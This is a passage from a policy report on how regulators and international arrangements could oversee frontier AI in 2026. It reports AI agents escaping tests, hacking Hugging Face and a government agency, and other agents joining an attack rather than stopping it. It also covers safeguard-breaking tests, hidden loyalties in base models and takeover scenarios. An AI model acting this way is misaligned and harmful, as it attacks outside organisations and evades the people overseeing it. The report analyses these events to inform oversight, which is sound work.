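The Commerce Department's record on chip exports is another indication of how well federal agencies withstand industry pressure. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It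 put export restrictions on Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. This sequence is a reason for caution about giving the department sole authority over frontier models, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the case.

### Congress since the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. They have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

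*AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, concludes that the new Congress can investigate, fund, delay and refuse, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature. Investigations could still matter a great deal, because committee chairs can subpoena documents that CAISI no longer publishes. The firm expects them to examine the voluntary reviews of frontier models.

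By the end of November, Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier AI safety. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. The proposal closest to becoming law was to limit chip sales to China through the annual defence bill.

Several pending bills would give the government powers it lacks. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use, because officials may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is close until it is too late to prevent it.

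The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it probably wouldn't have applied to that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

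### The state laws

California has the first American law that makes frontier developers report safety incidents. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

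California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. SB 53 requires reports of critical incidents but mostly defines them by death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. This is like requiring airlines to report crashes but not the near misses that might help prevent them. The federal guidance of October has a definition that covers the attack, but it creates no duty to report.

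New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines are probably less of a deterrent than the bad publicity. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 lets state officials halt a training run or keep a model off the market.

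Two other California bills concern who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state from 2027 and follow independence rules. Neither original bill required developers to have their models audited. Illinois has also passed legislation, SB 315.

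Federal officials have tried to limit how states regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". Utah's legislature, which was Republican like the president, considered a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate.

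The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and risk transparency. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two authors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Until Congress settles this, developers won't know how long the state laws will bind them.

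### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint.

The money has paid for useful work, including tests that show governments how well AI safeguards work. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had broken through the safeguards of every model it had tested, using methods that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. But breaking them had become harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

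UK AISI has no statutory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests unreleased models because developers let it. If it found a dangerous flaw, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it couldn't delay the release. A company could also refuse to let it test the next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful in public.

The same department also tries to attract AI investment, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. UK AISI publishes a lot of research that developers might find uncomfortable, and the department's dual role doesn't show that the institute softens its findings. But no law protects the institute's role, so ministers can change its priorities without a vote in Parliament.

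### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the broadest legal power over frontier models of any body considered here. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' turnover.

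The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees AI developers, had more than 125 staff in 2025. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and they also promote AI research and adoption. A panel of independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, supports the office. It could plausibly question developers' safety claims, but it would struggle to repeat much of their testing.

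Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first use of these powers in October, when the AI Office sent developers requests for information about their safety measures, outside testing and monitoring. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which happened in Europe. The latest replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), 126 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

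The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission had fined nobody by the end of November. Four months is slow compared with the attack, which lasted three days, but not unreasonably slow for a new regulator that has to build a case it can defend in court.

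The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that prompted the inquiry. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in such a test.

A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission has another argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers from development as well as use. Under this argument, a developer could have failed to assess its risks properly even if the test itself was exempt. If judges reject both arguments, Europe's strongest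 powers won't cover a dangerous model until its developer is ready to sell it.

The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could provoke trade retaliation. The Commission can still act against American developers, but member states that depend on trade with the United States have a reason to urge it not to.

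### The US–China channel

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The countries expected their next exchange by November. During a crisis, a quick message that an attack came from a runaway AI agent rather than an army could prevent retaliation.

The channel can pass on only what each government already knows and is willing to share. If an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese hospital, the US government might know no more about it than the Australian government knew about the Medicare files in July. There are no joint inspectors to check whether an explanation is true, and neither government can make the other stop a project.

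### The argument that institutions will adapt

People who are less worried about these weaknesses point to existing laws. Courts can award damages for negligence, consumer-protection agencies can punish false safety claims, and hacking has long been a crime. Clayton similarly tells developers that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". This is a good answer to the finding that CAISSI and UK AISI have no legal power, because courts and other agencies have it.

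Applying the old laws to autonomous agents is harder. The main US hacking statute punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission, so a developer whose agent did this unprompted can deny having intended it. Two pending bills would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by agents, which suggests the bills' sponsors aren't confident that existing law is enough.

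A lawsuit also needs a victim who knows about the harm, and Services Australia apparently didn't know for 84 days. The developer also couldn't pay for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1.25 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so liability would make it consider an expected loss of only $12.5 billion, an eighth of the expected damage.

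A more persuasive reply is that institutions learn after incidents, and there is some evidence of this from 2026. The US issued its guidance on control incidents 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider mandatory reporting, and Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. These responses partly address the findings on speed and expertise.

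But Australia has only agreed to consider a law, and Head Topics expects the reforms to take time because two ministries and the federal police have to coordinate them. American officials had also begun work on the problem before the summer. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, more than 400 participants identified gaps in monitoring and in ways to contain agents that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST published the workshop report more than five months later, after many of the incidents it might have helped with.

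*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but the paper stresses that this doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have had plenty of margin to begin with. A constant gap can also be unsafe. There is no agreed way to measure capability or control, so evidence that institutions are improving can't settle whether they are improving fast enough.

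Critics of early regulation also warn that it can entrench the leading companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If he is right, giving governments some of the legal authority they lack would do harm. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

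This objection is stronger against broad AI laws than against the frontier rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model would be exempt. The rules could still protect incumbents if the agencies based technical standards on the methods that OpenAI or Anthropic already use.

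*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case for expecting institutions to cope. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Before a hospital can safely hand over diagnoses to a better model, it has to test the system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, partly because they had to be redesigned around it.

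If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have more time to act than measurements of AI capability suggest, which weakens the finding that institutions are too slow. Regulators in medicine, finance and transport could then adapt their rules as their industries adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, such as better computer security, instead of trying to restrict who can build powerful models. They warn that these restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

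The Australian review supports them on resilience, if the agency's weak security helped the agent get in. Their account of slow adoption fits the other incidents less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that filed visa applications were still in testing, and they reached outside organisations before any hospital or bank had decided to trust them. Slow adoption protects people from the misuse of AI in their own workplaces but does little to protect them from what happens inside a developer. It also would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because only the developer would need to adopt its own AI.

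None of these replies addresses the finding about information. Old laws, new regulators and cautious customers depend on somebody noticing what an AI system has done. In the summer of 2026, governments often learned of this from the developers, who had sometimes found out late themselves.

| Criterion | US federal bodies | UK AISI | European Commission and its AI Office | California and New York |
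|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Weak: mostly what developers volunteer | Moderate: runs its own tests, but only with developers' consent | Moderate: can demand answers, but learned of some incidents from the press | Weak: California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face attack |
| Expertise | Moderate: skilled testers at CAISSI, but only $10 million a year | Strong: about £66 million a year and good results | Moderate: over 125 staff in 2025 with many other duties, plus a scientific panel | Limited: rely largely on developers' reports |
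| Legal authority | Weak: the Accord and the pre-release tests are voluntary | None over developers | Strong for models on the market, disputed for models in testing | Limited: can require reports and impose fines, but can't stop a release |
| Speed | Mixed: guidance within three months, but the Force's recommendations not due until February 2027 | Good: can test before release if invited | Slow so far: no formal proceedings by the end of November | Deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, which start only at discovery |
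| Independence | Weak: CAISSI reportedly answers informally to the White House | Moderate: depends on ministers and on developers' goodwill | Moderate: separate from the companies, but under US pressure | Moderate: separate from Washington, which is trying to limit state laws |
| Accountability | Weak at CAISSI, which no longer publishes assessments; Congress may investigate from January | Moderate: publishes research, and ministers answer to Parliament | Strong on paper: courts can review its decisions | Moderate: courts and elected legislatures can correct officials |

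## Arrangements that divide control

People who reject both sole control of AGI and an unregulated race usually want to divide control, so that nobody can abuse it without help from someone who could refuse. Their proposals divide different things. Several governments could vote on the decisions of one project. Investors around the world could own the developers while a government regulated them. One project could train the basic models and leave the rest to competing companies. A regulator could keep several developers at similar levels of capability, or almost everyone could have capable AI of their own.

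### A project run by several governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan for the coalition of democracies that he prefers to a single government. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

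The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what to align it to, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would have 15% of the votes between them, just enough to carry an American proposal past the two-thirds threshold. The United States could block any decision, and with nine founders, any four could block a major one.

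Without the requirement for the founders' consent, the allies might have no veto over major decisions. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds by itself. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' consent.

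In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill explains why he would fix and weight the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. He would also make the arrangement temporary, with members agreeing on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They could use AI to help design those terms.

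A treaty might not stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI was built, so MacAskill adds physical restraints. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would take at least two thirds of the founding members.

One way to divide control is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key in a mathematical curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of the fifth degree. If each of nine founders held one point on such a curve, any six could calculate the key, while five would learn nothing about it. But this protects stored weights better than a model in use, because a government that seized a running data centre might not need the key.

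The kill switches would therefore matter more, and they would be hard to design. Suppose each of the eight other founders has an independent 5% chance of using a switch by mistake or under pressure. If any one of them could shut the project down, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be 34%. Requiring three of them to act would cut that chance to 0.6%, but then three governments would have to react in time to a real American takeover. MacAskill suspects that the US government would reject kill switches anyway. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

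### How Intelsat worked

MacAskill modelled the voting rules on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone. It wanted partners partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other countries to host ground stations.

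The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim terms in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget but couldn't block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

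The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969. Permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running the system.

The United States accepted weaker terms later in exchange for control of the satellite network at the beginning. At the time, everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. With an AGI project, that lead might instead grow during an intelligence explosion. Washington could then refuse to renegotiate, and its allies would have little left to bargain with. AGI might also help the project's largest shareholder overpower the others, which a satellite network couldn't do.

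MacAskill can reply that the allies have more to bargain with now than they had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't yet replace, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. The allies could get real safeguards if they used this leverage before AGI existed. He also thinks the likely alternative is often an American project with no foreign votes. But he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

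### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Unlike Intelsat, the Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union's agreement. It was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department in March 1946. Oppenheimer's group proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw materials for atomic bombs and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if it collapsed.

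Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, and punishment for violations could include an atomic attack. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its resources in an initial survey, while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process partway after giving up very little.

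The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so the United States would have disarmed before anyone had set up a strong system of control. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the Security Council veto, and punish violations under their own laws. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

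Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda, and both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. According to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, talks went on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the agency the plan had proposed.

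The order of concessions would also matter for AGI. Under MacAskill's plan, countries outside the project would agree not to train models above 10^27 computing operations without the project's permission. In return they would get cheap access to some of its AI, a share of profits, and promises to respect their sovereignty. China could see this as another Baruch Plan, since it would give up its own frontier projects while the United States kept control of the joint one. The promises would be more convincing if China got something it could keep, such as chips or data centres on its own territory, at the same time as it stopped training these models.

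Some differences between nuclear weapons and AGI make agreement on AGI even harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that countries can detect nuclear tests from abroad and control the supply of nuclear materials with less disruption to industry. Additional nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful.

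### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger boards and operate within a government framework for safety. Bostrom thinks the current situation already resembles this model, and he takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

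The company's managers would decide what to build and sell. The host government, probably the United States, could block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate AI at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom also suggests that data centres could require regular coded messages from a minimum number of countries to keep running, so that a group of countries could stop them but no single country could.

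He argues that the model is fairer than an American state project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal stake and close to 1 if one person has everything. He roughly estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

This comparison is weak evidence of who has control, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread the votes widely too. However, Anthropic's founders kept a narrow majority of the general votes when the company went public.

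Shares give their owners part of the profits and sometimes a say in who runs the company. They also give rich and influential people in many countries a reason to oppose seizing the company, which is the protection Bostrom relies on most. A foreign government that expects to profit from American AGI may have slightly less reason to sabotage it, although Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep building its own.

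However, shares don't give their owners access to the AI. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #175* described a precedent for US export controls on models and for takedown orders on 90 minutes' notice, after Anthropic's Fable had been unavailable for a few weeks. A foreign investor could own part of a developer and still lose access to its model at short notice. Shares also don't help people who can't afford them, unless a government or charity invests on their behalf.

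Shares have value only while somebody enforces property rights. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) argues that capital will still matter after AGI only if many independent AI systems trade peacefully under existing laws. If a single AI could rearrange everything, the outcome would depend on what its makers had aligned it to instead of who owned shares.

Critics of the model therefore ask what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over. Bostrom answers that the government would regulate the company closely, perhaps with its own representatives inside, so each would have a kind of veto over the other. This would help if they disagreed, but it would do much less if the head of government worked with the company's leaders, which nonplus considers one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

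### A monopoly on training only

A single national project could train the base models, test them for catastrophic dangers and build the research agents it needed for that work. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt the models, turn them into products and compete to sell them. The project would decide what to train, though its government could stop it, and the companies would decide how to use the models within the law.

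This would end the race within the West to train base models. The project also couldn't favour its own products or lobby politicians with the profits from selling AI.

But the project would still have the most capable models and the computers to run them. Adapting a model takes far less work than training one from scratch, so whoever took over the project could soon have agents for hacking and propaganda as well as research. The research agents would be especially useful in an intelligence explosion. Supporters would rely on close monitoring, but they admit that nobody has yet shown that such limits would hold.

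A secret loyalty in the base model could also spread to every company's products. The companies might catch it, because each would examine the model for its own reasons. If five companies each had an independent 40% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that they would probably need the weights to search properly. But giving five companies the weights would create five more places to steal them from, which would undo much of the security benefit of having one project.

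The line between training and adapting is also less clear than it used to be, because developers now get much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning after the initial training. If private companies did that work, they could race each other at that stage instead, unless the law limited the computing power they used for it.

### Several developers under common limits

Under licensing, each company would decide what to train, but a regulator could refuse a very large training run. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to get permission for runs above 10^27 operations and to let inspectors check that they weren't training the AI to automate AI research. A national regulator could impose the same conditions without a joint project.

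A threshold for single training runs could miss some kinds of AGI. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* summarises a Google DeepMind paper's prediction that market incentives will favour many cheap, specialised agents working together. If a thousand small models together amounted to AGI, each might fall below the threshold and need no approval. The regulator would also have to look at how developers combined and used their models.

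To keep one company from getting far ahead, the law could require developers to give outsiders access to models close to the frontier. Cotra would go further and make them sell any model they use internally. Customers could then defend themselves with fairly recent AI, but the developer could still cut them off. Developers couldn't cut rivals off from older models if the law made them share the weights.

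The effect of sharing depends on the delay. If capability doubles every d months and developers must share weights after T months, the leader can be at most 2^(T/d) times as capable as a rival that has only the shared weights. The table compares a fixed delay of six months with the delay that would cap this ratio at four.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's maximum advantage with a six-month delay | Delay that limits the advantage to four times |
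|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 months |
| Half a month | 4,096 times | 1 month |

A rule that developers must share each model's weights with rivals after a fixed delay could be almost useless in an intelligence explosion, even if the delay seems strict at today's pace. The rule would work better if the delay depended on capability, so that a developer had to share a model once its newest one was four times as capable. Outsiders would have to measure capability, because the developer would have a reason to understate its progress. Rivals would also need enough computing power to run the weights.

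Sharing shortens the lead that could give a careful developer time to slow down for safety. Sharing alone could also make the companies race harder, so the approval rule would have to stop them from racing. Publishing the weights would make misuse easier. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving the weights only to licensed rivals with good security, but the rule would then not protect smaller organisations or most foreign countries.

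All this depends on a regulator that can measure models and enforce its decisions, and no existing body can do both. Such a regulator could also abuse its power by licensing only the government's friends, though appeals to independent courts would reduce that risk. On competence, supporters can reply that a state project or a training monopoly would need equally capable supervisors, and that having several developers would leave more people able to notice when the supervisors failed.

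A company far ahead of the others might also refuse to share its models. The regulator could prevent this by making developers deposit encrypted copies with several custodians as soon as they finished training. The custodians could then release a model on schedule without the developer's cooperation.

### Plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wants as many people as possible to have capable AI. In *Plural AI*, a November interview, Naam (2026) compares AI with the printing press and the internet and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks even competition between several closed developers is much safer than a single laboratory, and that publishing model weights adds further protection.

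Under this arrangement, ordinary laws apply but no central body makes decisions about AI. Developers choose which models to publish, and anyone with enough computers can run them. Nobody can veto a model once its weights are public. Widespread access to AI is supposed to prevent a takeover, and Naam wants people to use their systems to check each other's.

The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this idea, since the victim analysed it largely with its own AI. But many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack instead of stopping it. They came from one developer, so they are poor evidence of how independently built systems would behave. They do show why the number of agents matters less than how different they are, since a million copies of the same model could share a flaw or pursue the same aim. Beren distinguishes a world with a few competing AIs from a "fully diluted" one with almost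 countless AIs. A world where most people ran adapted versions of three base models would be closer to the first kind than it looked.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want tight control. He calls the fear of runaway AI largely hypothetical and points to more than a century of experience with concentrated power. That history gives good reason to fear tyranny, but we can't use it to judge how dangerous a new technology will be. When the possible harm is irreversible, waiting for extremely strong evidence is also risky.

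Naam told his interviewers that he would change his mind if he believed "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition is clear but narrow, because a model that is harmless by itself might still help a person make a pandemic virus. The evidence might also come after someone had published the weights. Naam could answer that closed models are still ahead of published ones, so a new danger would probably show up in them first. That would give a warning only if the closed models' developers looked for the danger and told others about it.

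The objection from misuse is strongest where attack is easier than defence. Suppose ten million people can use a model that would help them make a dangerous virus, and one in a million of them wants to make one. If defences have a 99% chance of stopping each of these ten people, the chance that at least one succeeds is still almost 10%. One of Naam's readers raised this objection by asking him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

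Naam expects defenders to win in software eventually, although he thinks intrusions will get worse first. This seems plausible, because a software company can use AI to find a flaw and then send a fix to all its users. A new biological virus, however, could spread to several continents before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. So someone could reasonably favour wide access to AI that finds software flaws and oppose it for AI that designs viruses. Naam also argues that measures to prevent misuse can lead to totalitarianism. That is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, but it doesn't reduce the danger from such a virus.

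### Which arrangement is best against which danger

The following judgements assume that each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | Seizure of power | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project run by several governments | Good if it uses its lead to pause | Good if so many members can keep secrets | Fair: allies can block, but the US could defect | Poor if China stays out, good if it joins |
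| Open global investment | Depends on the host government's rules | Depends on the same rules | Fair while property rights hold | Fair: rivals share the profits |
| Monopoly on training only | Good if the project is careful | Fair: several companies sell access | Poor if the project breaks its limits | Poor: it resembles a national project |
| Several regulated developers | Good if the limits bind everyone | Fair if only licensed rivals get weights | Good if sharing keeps up with progress | Fair: no single Western project to fear |
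| Wide distribution | Poor: nobody can order a pause | Poor where attack is easier | Good unless a closed developer pulls far ahead | Fair: rivals share the technology, but so do reckless states |

The choice between them depends mainly on two beliefs. One is about whether AI will keep improving gradually or go through an intelligence explosion. The other is about whether widely available AI will help defenders more than attackers, including defenders against AI that has escaped human control.

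| Progress | Advantage | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Defence | Wide distribution | Open global investment | Monopoly on training only |
| Gradual | Attack | Several regulated developers | Open global investment with strict safety rules | Wide distribution |
| Explosive | Defence | Several regulated developers, with sharing tied to capability | Project run by several governments | Open global investment in a single company |
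| Explosive | Attack | Project run by several governments | Monopoly on training only | Wide distribution |

If progress is gradual and defence is easier than attack, published models stay close enough to the frontier to protect people, and a monopoly risks tyranny for little benefit. If attack is easier, somebody has to restrict the most dangerous models, but a regulator can do this without merging the developers.

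In an intelligence explosion, even a lag of a few months could leave published models so far behind the leader's that publishing them would no longer disperse much power. Sharing newer models quickly could still prevent one company from dominating if defence is easier than attack. But if attack is easier, sharing them would be too dangerous, and the choice is then who should run a tightly guarded project. Several governments are preferable to one, because a would-be dictator would have to get past the others.

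If the allies could not restrain Washington, a joint project would differ less from a national one. There may also be too little time to set up a joint project. Intelsat's founders needed two years to get from the American law to the interim agreement, and less was at stake with satellites. Governments would have to agree on terms before an intelligence explosion began, while many of them still doubted that it would happen.

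## The capacity needed before deployment

Every arrangement for dividing control, except wide distribution, relies on a public body that can examine frontier models and stop a dangerous one. No existing body can do both, so some people think nobody should use an AI system above a certain level of capability, even inside the company that trained it, until public institutions have a specified set of capacities.

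Because the condition applies to institutions, a company could build a safe model and still have to wait to deploy it. Ordinary chatbots would be exempt. The capability level that triggers the condition could differ for each danger. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). For automated research, the threshold might be the ability to do most of the work of the developer's own researchers. Inspectors would need to examine a model that reached it before the model had any customers.

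### Why the institutions should come first

The argument starts from harms that nobody can undo, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. Suppose society loses 1 unit of benefit by waiting a year for better institutions, which would cut the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. If the disaster would do 20 units of repairable damage, the institutions prevent 0.4 units of damage on average, and waiting isn't worth it. If it would do 200 units of permanent damage, they prevent 4 units, and waiting is clearly worth it. Someone who expects AI accidents to be repairable can therefore reject the claim without disputing anything else in it.

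The next premise is that institutions take years to build. Amodei wrote in June that safety advocates had mostly asked for policies that keep options open or prepare for a fast reaction later, because nothing stronger seemed possible. By September he was more worried, and warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet. An agency that needs two years to hire its staff would not be ready in time.

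Governments sometimes move much faster. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and within a year the agency had hired more than 40,000 airport screeners. But Congress acted only after the attacks, and people can learn to screen luggage in a few weeks.

The last premise is that a powerful developer is harder to regulate after deployment. By then hospitals and armies may depend on its models, and millions of people may hold its shares through their pensions. The US government can break up very large companies, as it did with Standard Oil and AT&T. But the AT&T case took about nine years from the first filing to the break-up, and in that time an AI developer, unlike AT&T, might build AI that is better at legal work than the government's lawyers.

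### Seeing inside a developer

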